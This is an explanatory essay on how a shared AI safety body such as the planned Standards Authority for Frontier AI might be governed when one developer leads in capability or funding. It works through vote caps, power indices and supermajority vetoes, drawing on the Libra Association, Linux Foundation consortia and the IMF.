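# How to govern a shared AI safety body when one firm leads in capability and funding

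## What shared AI safety bodies are and what it means for one firm to dominate them

A shared AI safety body is an organisation that several competing AI companies set up to write, test or enforce safety rules for their own models. These companies are frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest current capability. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. One shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, has existed since 2023. In autumn 2026, three of its founders were planning another with a larger role.

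A shared AI safety body is in an awkward position because the firms it oversees pay for it and employ most of the people who understand the technology. At any moment, one of those firms will also have the largest share of the capability, the money, or both. Whichever company that is at the time is the leading firm, and the practical problem is whether anyone else in the body can act against it.

### Trade associations, standards bodies and self-regulators

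A trade association exists to serve its members, who pay dues, choose the board, and can change rules they dislike. It often publishes good safety advice, but expulsion is usually the harshest penalty it can impose on a member.

A standards body writes technical documents, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels. Such a code is voluntary until a legislature copies it into law or an insurer refuses to cover boilers that fail it. Engineers from the manufacturers do much of the drafting because they know the products, so a company that wants influence over a standard consistently sends good people to the committee.

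A self-regulatory organisation goes further by making rules for its own industry and punishing members who break them, usually under the supervision of a government agency. These categories overlap, since associations publish standards and some self-regulators began as associations, so it is more useful to classify a body by what a firm loses if it refuses to comply than by the body's name. In an association, the firm loses its place among its peers. Under a technical standard, it loses whatever benefits customers, insurers and legislators have tied to compliance. Under a self-regulator backed by statute, it can lose the right to do business.

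The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association by this measure and in law. It is an American non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Membership fees fund its work, which is mostly publishing papers on good practice and running channels for members to share information about threats. Each member firm has one seat on the board, which is a real protection because a firm with more revenue gets no extra votes. But only developers vote on the board, so nobody from outside the industry can break a tie or force an item onto the agenda. The Forum also cannot order a member to hold back a model.

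The companies cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States, as a model for a stronger body. FINRA writes conduct rules, its staff examine the firms, and its hearing panels can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, oversees FINRA. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which approves or rejects most of them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, inspect FINRA, remove its officers for cause and revoke its registration. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court of appeals. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA, so expulsion ends a firm's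 business with the American public.

Brokerage is also an easier industry to run this way because FINRA has more than three thousand member firms and could lose nearly any one of them without much trouble. If one founder left a body that had three, the body would lose a third of its founding members.

### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, introduced the FINRA comparison in July 2026. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), published on 14 July, he wanted a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he was open to either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. He expected funding to "likely mostly come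 from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), because the body would have to hire first-rate engineers and pay for computing power to test at scale. The proposal therefore depended on member funding from the start, and for a respectable reason, since an underfunded body would test models poorly.

The companies first hoped for federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives more weight to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. 李 adds that the White House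 then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree among themselves before the government intervened further. Congress was moving slowly, with midterm elections due in November.

This episode weakened the comparison with FINRA, because most of FINRA's power over a reluctant member comes from statute and the public agency that oversees it. The firms had asked for a private regulator with a public agency above it, but when the order failed they went ahead with the private regulator alone.

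The talks became public in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their discussions before the essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on the idea. Nearly all later coverage relies on The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. Citing people familiar with the matter, it described a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

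OpenAI has confirmed the cooperation and the FINRA model. The name, timetable and design details come from unnamed people who spoke to one outlet, and Stan notes that The Next Web had not independently verified them.

The plan, as 李 relays it, gives SAFA four jobs. It would support third-party testing before a developer deploys a model. It would write the rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would spell out what the laboratories' existing voluntary promises require in practice, since a promise to test "adequately" means little until somebody specifies the tests. And it would certify outside auditors. The first three are ordinary work for a standards body, but certification would also let SAFA refuse or withdraw an auditor's licence, so an auditor who has annoyed a large client would have reason to worry about losing it.

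The working group had left major questions open, including whether SAFA should run safety and capability tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted additional tests, but they had not agreed how to divide the work. SAFA also had no membership rules and, according to Stan, no enforcement powers, which it would need for the label "self-regulatory organisation" to be accurate.

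Scope was the most contentious of these points. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the people who described the plan did not expect the first round to include Meta or the many developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Critics inside the industry feared a barrier to entry that would keep such developers from taking part in the drafting. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said more generally that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution, whether or not it solves anything.

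In early December 2026, SAFA still looked like a plan. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was still calling for industrywide standards to be created, do Rosario reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). Eight days later, Amodei took his case to Congress with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reposted by Ya Libnan, found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The only joint commitment it listed was a voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates for internal controls and outside auditors. This does not rule out unpublicized progress on SAFA, and the companies' own target date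 had not yet passed.

### Dominance in capability, dominance in funding

A firm can dominate a shared AI safety body through its capability or its funding. It helps to consider these separately because they work differently and can belong to different companies, though people who worry that one firm will run such a body tend to picture a single "biggest lab".

A firm dominates in capability when its best model is so far ahead that rivals need a long time to catch up, so its lead is most naturally measured in time. A composite index, which combines many tests into one score, allows a rough estimate. If the best score rises by $s$ points a year and the leader is $g$ points ahead of the second firm, the lead is about $12g/s$ months. For example, on a hypothetical index that rises 12 points a year, a 3-point gap is a three-month lead, which is long enough to win customers but probably too short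 for a standards committee to finish a draft.

Public indices rank the models that outsiders can use, but a safety body's hardest decisions concern models that a company has trained and not released. The gap in capability between the two may be wide. According to the Axios column on Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed in November 2026 that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Pachocki's proposal would help a little. He wants common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), which a developer can compute during training. But perplexity scores are comparable only when every developer uses the same test text and corrects for differences in how its model splits text into pieces, so somebody has to hold the text and check the calculations. Pachocki did not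 say where the first limit should be.

If member $i$ contributes $c_i$ to the body, its share of the funding is $c_i / \sum_j c_j$, and the member is dominant when the body could not do its work without that share. Which firm is dominant depends on how fees are set. If three members pay equal fees, each supplies a third of the budget, so losing any one of them would hurt the body. If fees are proportional to AI revenue, the firm that sells the most AI pays the most. If they are proportional to total revenue, Google pays the most almost regardless of how its models are doing, because the revenue of its parent company Alphabet, most of it from advertising, is several times that of either OpenAI or Anthropic. Contributions in kind also count, so a company that lends the body engineers or computing time may be its largest supporter without appearing on the fee schedule.

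Profits and a strong stock-market debut are evidence of a firm's commercial strength, but only weak evidence that it has the most capable unreleased model. In September 2026 Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei's essay, thought that Anthropic was winning the race, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* pointed to its two consecutive profitable quarters and preparations for a stock-market listing. The shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, and *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, from Asianet Newsable, reported that they rose 17 per cent that day before losing momentum. The listing does help with setting fees, because a public company has to publish audited accounts, so OpenAI and Google can now see Anthropic's revenue.

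Several firms are close in capability, and the lead has changed often. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, four companies held first place in under a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2024, OpenAI regained first place within weeks, a Google model took it in August, and xAI's Grok 3 had it by February 2025. The Arena measures user preference rather than danger, but the order has changed in other rankings too. Amodei has said that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If the leading firm is only months ahead, a few such delays can change who leads.

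Because the lead changes hands, a rule written against Anthropic or OpenAI would soon be out of date. The rules have to apply to whichever firm is ahead. As long as no company knows whether it will lead in two years, each has some reason to accept limits on the leader, since it may be the one that needs protection. That reason fades once one firm pulls clearly ahead, so the time to settle a constitution is before then.

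Amodei would say that a strong leader can be an asset. He calls Anthropic's strategy the "Race to the Top" and argues that responsible practices spread when rivals lose recruits and customers to the firm that adopts them. He thinks this works better from the front, "because you can pull others upward with more force", but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to the front to set an example also induces others to race, which is a bad trade if the example is not good enough.

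If Amodei is right about the mechanism, it explains how a leading firm can raise standards for the others. It helps little when the shared body has to tell the leader to stop, because no firm is further ahead to set a higher standard for it. Amodei seems to accept this, since later in the same essay, in a passage thezvi quotes, he warns that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

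### Six routes from dominance to control

Having the best model or paying the largest fee gives a company authority over a safety body only through the body's rules, and there are six places where this can happen.

Voting power is the most visible form of dominance. If members get votes in proportion to their fees and a proposal needs two thirds of the votes to pass, a member that pays 35 per cent of the fees can block any proposal alone, though it cannot pass one alone. Equal votes remove that advantage, but if decisions must be unanimous, every member has a veto, including the dominant firm.

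Membership determines who votes and, in SAFA's case, whose models are evaluated. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the dispute was over "who writes [the rules], who gets to participate" (The Straits Times quotes him at more length). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a related complaint about Amodei's legislative outline, saying that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but developers of small custom models cannot. Cohere competes with the firms Gomez accuses, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the mechanism he describes is real. A membership threshold set just below the founders' own models binds every later entrant to rules it had no part in writing, though a threshold set too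 high can leave out a dangerous model altogether.

A member firm can also gain influence through the council that takes the safety decisions, most obviously by filling a seat with its own employee. The harder problem is that few people are qualified to serve. 李's possible scientific advisers for SAFA include Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. The working group had not approached everyone on its lists. Both are plausible choices given their expertise, but Christiano would have ties to a prospective member, the government's tester and the new body at once. A rule that excludes everyone with such ties may exclude most of the people able to interpret a test result, so the rules on appointment, pay and removal have to protect the council's independence instead.

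A company that pays a large part of a shared safety body's budget has influence mainly because it could stop paying. It doesn't need to ask for favours, because the director already knows what losing its fees would do to the budget. The timing of the fees matters as much as their size, since a member that has paid five years in advance has far less leverage than one that pays each quarter.

Information may be the strongest route to dominance, and a leader in capability has it even when members have equal votes and pay equal fees. Only the developer has the unreleased model, the training records and the engineers who know where the model behaved oddly. If the body cannot run its own tests, it must rely on information from the company that wants to release the model. Industry insiders already doubt that CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine the newest systems properly, according to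 ETV Bharat. A private body that borrowed testers from its members would not obviously do better, since the most useful testers would come from the leading firm.

Finally, a leading firm can threaten to leave the body or never join it. Zuckerberg has shown that a large developer can stay out. He rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products. A broker cannot stay out of FINRA and remain a broker. In a passage carried by Ya Libnan, Amodei concludes that the "only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

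The routes to dominance are connected, so a rule that closes one gives the firm more reason to use the others. A strict cap on votes, for example, makes membership less attractive to the dominant firm. If the firm would lose little by leaving, it can demand concessions for staying, perhaps a friendlier council or a narrower right to inspect. A designer who looks only at the voting rules will miss these concessions because they are elsewhere in the bylaws.

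### The test of real oversight

The main test of whether the leading firm dominates a shared safety body is whether the body can reach, publish and enforce a decision that the firm opposes. For example, the body's testers might conclude that the firm's next model should not be released until the firm fixes a fault, and the firm might disagree.

To reach a decision, the body needs evidence that the developer does not control, a majority that the developer cannot block, and a rule for deadlocks. If the model is released whenever the members fail to agree, the leading firm can get its way by stalling. To publish its findings, the body must not be bound by a confidentiality agreement that lets the developer suppress them, though some findings about dangerous capabilities should stay private for a time. The body can enforce its decision only if defying it would leave the developer worse off than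 delaying the release.

The Frontier Model Forum fails at the last step and has never claimed otherwise. FINRA can take all three steps against any single broker, backed by the SEC and the courts. According to the reports, SAFA plans to use testing and certified auditors, which would provide some of what the first step requires. For the second step, it has rules for reporting incidents, but there is no public information about who could read the incident reports. No provisions for the third step have been made public.

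A body that has never disagreed with its leading member may be powerless, or the member may have behaved well. The two look the same from outside, so the evidence for this test has to come from the written rules and from occasions when somebody tried to use them. The leading firm also has reason to fear a body in which its rivals can outvote it. Rivals gain whenever the leader slows down, so they may well stop a model that was safe. A good design therefore gives the power to overrule the leading firm to people who do not profit from using it.

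## Vote weights and vote caps

The bylaws of a shared safety body must set each member's vote weight, the number of votes it casts. The simplest rule gives every firm one vote, as the Frontier Model Forum does with its board seats. A body can also allocate votes in proportion to dues, much as companies allocate votes by shares. A vote cap is a compromise that allocates votes by dues but limits how many one member can hold. Square-root weights are another compromise, under which a firm must pay four times as much to double its votes.

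The firm that has put in the most money has the most to lose if the body works badly, which is a reason to give votes in proportion to dues, even if that sounds crude for a safety body. Proportional votes are also hard to game, because a company that splits into two members keeps the same total. Splitting would double its votes under one vote per firm and multiply them by about 1.4 under square-root weights, so those two rules depend on a good definition of a separate member.

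Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946 for assemblies whose delegates represent populations of different sizes. In a population of $N$ independent voters, the chance that one person's vote decides the result falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Giving each delegate a weight proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ offsets this, so citizens of large and small countries have about the same influence. Two academics at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków proposed this system for the Council of the European Union in 2004. The derivation assumes independent voters, so it doesn't carry over to weights based on dues. For a safety body, the square root is just a convenient way to shrink large differences.

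### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its voting power, meaning how often its vote changes the result. Suppose three firms hold 49, 26 and 25 votes, and a proposal needs more than half. Any two of them can pass it, so all three have the same power. If the second firm transfers one vote to the largest, the largest can block any proposal. If it gains one more, it can pass any proposal alone.

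The Banzhaf index puts a number on this. A coalition is any set of members who vote yes together, and it wins if its votes meet the quota, the share a proposal needs in order to pass. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Let $\eta_i$ be the number of winning coalitions to which member $i$ is critical. Its Banzhaf index is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j},$$

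which is the member's share of all the cases in which removing somebody turns a win into a loss.

Suppose five firms, A to E, have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 votes in proportion to their dues, and a proposal needs more than half of the 100 votes to pass. A has exactly 50 votes, as do the other four firms combined, so neither side can pass a proposal alone. A and any one other firm have at least 55 votes, which is enough. The winning coalitions are therefore A plus any non-empty group of the other four, which gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ coalitions.

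A is critical to all fifteen coalitions. B is critical only to the coalition of A and B, because any larger coalition containing both would still win with A and another partner if B left. The same goes for C, D and E. That makes 15 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 19 critical cases, so A has half the votes but 15/19, or about 79 per cent, of the power. Each of the others has 1/19, about 5 per cent, even though B pays four times as much as E.

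The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, also measures voting power, but it uses the order in which members join a coalition. Members join one at a time, and the member whose votes first carry the coalition over the quota is pivotal. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal. In the example, A is pivotal unless it joins first, so its index is 4/5, or 80 per cent. The two indices can give different results in larger bodies, but the choice between them doesn't affect the argument here.

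Both indices describe the voting rules without considering what a vote is about. Banzhaf's treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, which is false for a vote on whether to delay the leader's next model, since all four rivals might gain from the delay. The index is much more useful for finding out what a set of bylaws permits than for predicting a particular vote.

With three members and a simple majority, it makes no difference how SAFA's founders divide the votes as long as none of them reaches half. Negotiating over whether the leader should have 35 or 45 per cent would therefore be pointless. A fourth member would change this. 李 reports that Meta could later come under SAFA's standards if its models reached the relevant threshold. If Meta also received an equal vote, a majority would take three of the four firms, so the leader could block a proposal with one ally.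 The leader also needs one ally in a body of three equal members, but there it has only two rivals to seek support from instead of three. Enlarging the body can thus make it easier for the leader to block proposals, even though the new member was supposed to help restrain it.

### What a cap changes

If a cap limits A to 25 votes and discards the other 25, the weights become 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5. These add up to 75, so a proposal needs at least 38 votes. A is critical when its partners have fewer than 38 votes without A but at least 38 with it. Since all the weights are multiples of five, the partners must have between 15 and 35 votes. Ten groups fit: B; C; B and C; B and D; B and E; C and D; C and E; D and E; B, D and E; and C, D and E.

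The same count gives 6 critical cases each for B and C, and 2 each for D and E. The total is 26, so A's power is 10/26, about 38 per cent. A has also lost its veto, because B and C can now outvote it if either D or E joins them. A can still stop a proposal by winning over B or C, since the others can't outvote it without both. If B routinely votes with A, the pair have 45 of the 75 votes and the cap has achieved very little.

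A's power appears to have halved, partly because B and C now have some. If the other firms voted by tossing coins, A's vote would have decided the result in 15 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes before the cap. With the cap, it would decide the result in 10 of the 16 (63 per cent), so A is still a very strong member.

The wording of the cap also matters. A limit of 25 votes out of 100 gives A a third of the vote rather than a quarter, because discarding A's excess leaves only 75 votes. Holding A to a quarter by discarding votes requires a cap of 15, which also takes votes from B and gives A, B and C equal weight. More generally, in a body of $n$ members somebody must hold at least $1/n$ of the votes, so three founders cannot agree to a cap of 25 per cent each unless somebody else votes as well.

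A more serious mistake is to cap votes without adjusting the quota. Suppose the drafters discard 25 of A's votes but forget to change a clause that requires 51 votes. The other four firms together have 50, so nothing passes without A, and A keeps its veto despite the cap. The quota must be based on the votes that remain after the cap.

The body can redistribute the excess votes instead of discarding them. If A's 25 spare votes are split equally among the other four firms, each receives 6.25. B then has 26.25, which is above the cap, so its excess goes to C, D and E. The final weights, from A to E, are 25, 25, 21.7, 16.7 and 11.7. A now has a quarter of the votes and 24 per cent of the power, and E, which pays 5 per cent of the dues, has more than 11 per cent of the votes. Sharing the excess in proportion to dues would favour the smallest firms less, and would produce the same shares as discarding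 each firm's votes above 15.

The spare votes could also go to people who do not work for any member. The table compares the rules. "Overrule" means to pass a proposal that A opposes, and the last row assumes that the independent voters vote together.

| Rule | Votes of A, B, C, D, E | A's share of votes | A's Banzhaf power | Who can overrule A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to dues | 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 50% | 79% | Nobody |
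| One vote per firm | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 20% | Any three others |
| Square root of dues | 7.1, 4.5, 3.9, 3.2, 2.2 | 34% | 38% | B and C, with D or E |
| Cap of 25, excess discarded | 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 33% | 38% | B and C, with D or E |
| Cap of 25, excess shared equally | 25, 25, 21.7, 16.7, 11.7 | 25% | 24% | B, with any two of C, D and E |
| Cap of 25, excess to independents | 25, 20, 15, 10, 5, and 25 for the independents | 25% | 26% | The independents and B, with C or D; or the independents with C, D and E |

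The same coalitions win here under square-root weights and the cap of 25, so the choice between them depends on how each responds when dues change. If A's dues doubled, the cap would still hold it at 25 votes, while square-root weights would give it 10 votes against 13.7 for the rest. A would then have 42 per cent of the votes and be closer to regaining a veto. A cap is the safer rule if one firm might get far ahead of the others.

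Only the cap in the last row denies A a veto while also preventing its four rivals from overruling it without the independents' agreement. The rivals have only 50 of the 100 votes because they pay no more than half the dues. If they paid 60 per cent, they could outvote A and the independents together, and the body would have to give the independents more votes.

If dues are voluntary and votes depend on them, a cap leaves A with no voting reason to pay for more than 25 votes, and the body could lose a quarter of its income. Dues therefore need a formula separate from the votes.

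### The Libra Association's cap

Facebook faced a version of this problem in 2019, when it proposed a digital currency called Libra and few people wanted Facebook to run it. The currency was to belong to an association of companies and non-profits, each operating part of the network. The Libra Association's *Overview* (2019) proposed voting rules for the members to discuss. A founding member would have to invest at least $10 million and would get one vote in the association's council for each $10 million invested. The stated reason for weighting votes by investment was that a stake reflected a member's commitment to the network.

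The cap limited each founding member to the greater of one vote or 1 per cent of all the votes in the council, however much it invested. One per cent exceeds one vote only when there are more than 100 votes in total. The association had announced 28 founders, so the rule amounted to one vote per founder until the council grew considerably. A company that invested $100 million, enough for ten votes without the cap, would have cast only one.

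The other nine votes would have gone to the association's board, which could delegate them to non-profits and research institutions that could not afford $10 million. Each recipient was subject to the same cap, and together they could hold no more than a third of the council's votes. If the board had votes left over, it could share them equally among the other founders. It is unclear how that would have worked, since founders already at the cap could not hold more votes, which is the problem B has in the five-firm example.

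A bigger gap in the proposal was that the cap covered only founding members. Companies that joined later because they held Libra for customers would get votes according to how much they held, without a limit, and together they were to have at least 20 per cent of the votes within five years. A large exchange could have joined late and outweighed every founder. An AI safety body that capped only its founders' votes would have the same gap, and the next leading firm may well be a later member.

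Removing a founder that no longer met the eligibility criteria needed two thirds of all the votes instead of a simple majority. So did changing the governance rules, the eligibility criteria, the policy on incentive payments or the policy for managing the currency's reserve. The document required "at least" two thirds in one place and more than two thirds in another. The difference would matter little in a council of 28, but in a body of three equal members, two votes are exactly two thirds, so requiring more than two thirds would give every member a veto.

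The cap did help with recruitment. Kathryn Haun, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a conference in June 2019 that the promise of "an equal vote" was among the key factors in the firm's decision to join (Fortune, 2019). She had a strong reason to reassure an audience worried about Facebook, but the logic is sound, because a smaller company gets little from joining a body in which its vote can never matter.

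By October the members had dropped weighting by investment. The Libra Association's *Inaugural meeting minutes* (2019) record 21 members and interim articles that gave each one vote in the council. The council needed a two-thirds majority to admit or expel a member, appoint or remove directors, amend the articles, change key policies or dissolve the association. Facebook, through its subsidiary Calibra, had one of the 21 council votes and one of the five board seats, so its formal weight was about 5 per cent on the council and 20 per cent on the board.

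Even that understates Facebook's position, because its engineers had done much of the work on the technology and the association expected the company to keep a leadership role through 2019. A cap on votes does not limit this kind of influence. The association also had little chance to test the rules, since the project closed in 2022 without launching its currency.

The interim articles also barred members from voting on any matter in which they had a conflicting material financial interest, in effect capping their votes at zero on those questions. This would stop a developer from voting on a review of its own model, but its competitors also have a financial interest, since they gain from a delay. A strict reading would bar all of SAFA's founders from voting, while a loose one would bar only the leader. The rule works only if at least one remaining voter has no commercial stake.

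### Board seats by membership tier

Many technology consortia limit votes in a less visible way, by selling tiered memberships with board seats attached. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects for the companies that rely on them, does this for several AI projects. One is the PyTorch Foundation, which supports widely used tools for building AI models. Under the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, with a charter amended on 1 January 2026, a Platinum member pays $350,000 a year, commits for two years and appoints one director. Gold members pay $150,000 each and get one director for every three members. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their headcount, and get one director for every ten members, up to three in all. Each of these tiers gets at least one director if it has any members. Non-profits pay nothing and may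 get a single director if the board decides to seat one.

Each director has one vote, and a company and its subsidiaries count as a single member. A leading firm therefore cannot buy a second seat, which caps both its votes and its membership fees. It has no voting advantage over other Platinum members.

Members below Platinum get less representation for their fees than the price list suggests. Three Gold members together pay $450,000 for one shared seat, $100,000 more than a Platinum member pays for a seat of its own. The board also rounds the number of seats down, so five Gold members, who together pay $750,000, still share one. Each Gold or Silver member may nominate an employee, but the governing board picks the representatives from among the nominees, so the Platinum directors help select who represents the other members.

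The Agentic AI Foundation involves these firms more directly. It maintains shared software standards for AI agents (systems that use tools and carry out tasks by themselves), and its projects include one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. When the Linux Foundation (2025) announced it in December 2025, the Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation's price list limits Platinum membership to eight firms and marks it as unavailable. Each Platinum member pays $350,000 a year and has a guaranteed board seat. A Gold member pays $200,000 and may nominate a candidate for a shared seat.

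In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) admitted 79 new Silver members and 18 new Gold members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Red Hat. At the listed rates, the 18 Gold members would together pay $3.6 million a year, compared with $2.8 million from all eight Platinum members. The newcomers brought more money but did not get guaranteed seats, so the founders' seats are closer to a privilege for joining first than a return on their dues.

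Membership tier also affects who holds technical roles. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the committee that sets requirements for new projects and reviews proposals has one representative from each Platinum member. Platinum members also chaired all seven working groups that the board set up, including those on security and regulatory alignment. The LF AI & Data Foundation (2024) similarly reserves the offices of chair and treasurer for its top tier, although representatives of its general members also sit on the board.

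A body can cap its top membership tier as a whole. FINOS, a Linux Foundation project for financial companies, requires the number of Platinum members to stay at least seven below the maximum size of its board. With a board of 19, that leaves 37 per cent of the seats for others. But the board may raise its own maximum to 27, which would cut that share to 26 per cent, a drop that reserving a percentage of seats would prevent.

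Tiers are therefore fairly good at stopping one firm from dominating its peers, but bad at stopping a group of rich firms from dominating everyone else. This may be tolerable for shared software, because the code is open and a firm that loses a vote can copy it and develop its own version. A firm can't do the same with a safety certificate, because the certificate's value depends on who issued it. The Linux Foundation (2026) moved closer to certification in June 2026 with the Appia Foundation, which is to write criteria for testing and auditing AI systems. Losing a vote on such criteria could harm a developer far more than losing one on a software library.

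### Whether a cap is fair to the leading firm

A leading firm has serious grounds to object to a cap. In the five-firm example with a cap of 25, B, C and E can pass a testing programme over A's objection, even though together they pay 40 per cent of the dues and A pays half. They might also set the threshold for an expensive test just above their own best models, so that only A has to take it. A knows the most about models at that level, so its engineers may be the only people who can see that the test measures the wrong thing.

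Part of this complaint is about money, and a limit on what members can be required to spend would address it without giving A more votes. The part about knowledge is harder to address. A's superior knowledge entitles it to a proper hearing, and a sensible body would let it answer a proposal in writing before the vote. But a written answer will do little to sway rivals who profit from ignoring it. Giving spare votes to independents would help A more than a right of reply, because its rivals would then have to persuade someone who gains nothing from delaying A.

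Some harms are bad enough that the leader should not have to rely on winning a vote to prevent them. A majority might order it to send testers a copy of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone who stole that file would have the model. A majority might also demand training methods that a rival could use. The leader can reasonably ask for narrow rights to protect against both. It could refuse to let the weights leave its own secure systems, provided that testers could work there, and it could refuse to show trade secrets to competitors' staff while still showing them to independent testers under a duty of confidence. These rights would affect how a test takes place, but would give the firm no say over whether it takes place or what happens if the model fails.

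Existing charters contain parts of this arrangement. Under the PyTorch agreement, the Linux Foundation acquires no rights in a member's patents, copyrights or trade secrets. The charter also keeps the board out of technical management and requires four fifths of the board to approve replacing PyTorch's lead maintainer, who has chief responsibility for the code. The prpl Foundation is an industry group for software in home routers and similar devices. Its *Bylaws and Antitrust Policy* requires a supermajority and a separate vote of the Platinum directors to change the listed privileges of Platinum members, the top tier. This clause lets Platinum members defend their own privileges but gives them no special power over the rest of the group's business. None of these rules was written for dangerous models, so they show only that companies will accept protections of limited scope.

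If a firm can decide for itself when its narrow right applies, it effectively has a general veto, because almost any serious test of a frontier model touches security or trade secrets. The Libra Association sent disputes between itself and its members to arbitration in Switzerland. A safety body could do the same with a firm's claim that its right applies, using an arbitrator who understands the technology and works for none of the members. The body would also need a rule on whether the firm may release the model while the arbitrator is deciding.

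## Supermajority rules, vetoes and default outcomes

The default outcome is the rule that applies when nobody has decided otherwise. It determines whether a firm may release its model while an arbitrator considers a dispute, and it also applies whenever a vote fails. Votes fail more often when the quota is high, so a supermajority rule, which sets the quota above one half, gives a lot of power to whoever prefers the default.

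### The blocking condition

Suppose a proposal passes when members with at least a share $q$ of all the votes support it, and a member with share $s$ votes no. The other members have $1-s$ between them. If $1-s<q$, the proposal fails even if they all vote yes. The member can therefore block alone when

$$s > 1-q.$$

A two-thirds quota gives a veto to any member with more than a third of the votes, and an 85 per cent quota gives one to any member with more than 15 per cent. If the bylaws require more than a share $q$ of the votes, rather than at least $q$, a member with exactly $1-q$ can also block. This is why firm A could block with 50 of 100 votes before the cap.

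A vote cap therefore prevents a veto only if it is no higher than $1-q$, measured as a share of the votes that remain after capping. A body that caps members at 25 per cent and later raises its quota from 75 to 80 per cent without lowering the cap gives every member at the cap a veto.

The highest quota that gives no member a veto is lower in a smaller body. Among $n$ members, at least one has $1/n$ or more of the votes, so any quota above $1-1/n$ gives that member a veto. For SAFA's three founders the limit is two thirds, and a two-thirds quota avoids a veto only if they have equal votes.

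### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has 191 member countries that vote roughly in proportion to their financial contributions. Major policy decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so any country with more than 15 per cent can block them alone. The United States has 16.49 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. No other country has nearly enough votes to do so. Based on the voting weights listed in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025), Japan and China could not block a decision even together, though they could if Germany joined them.

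The United States holds its veto by only about one and a half percentage points. Lowering the threshold to 83 per cent would end the veto, and recalculating the shares might too. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that the formula used in 2010 would now reduce the American share by around 2.5 points. But the United States can block both changes. Amending the IMF's founding articles takes three fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, and changing the contributions also takes 85 per cent. The founders of a safety body should expect a veto in their first bylaws to be just as hard to remove.

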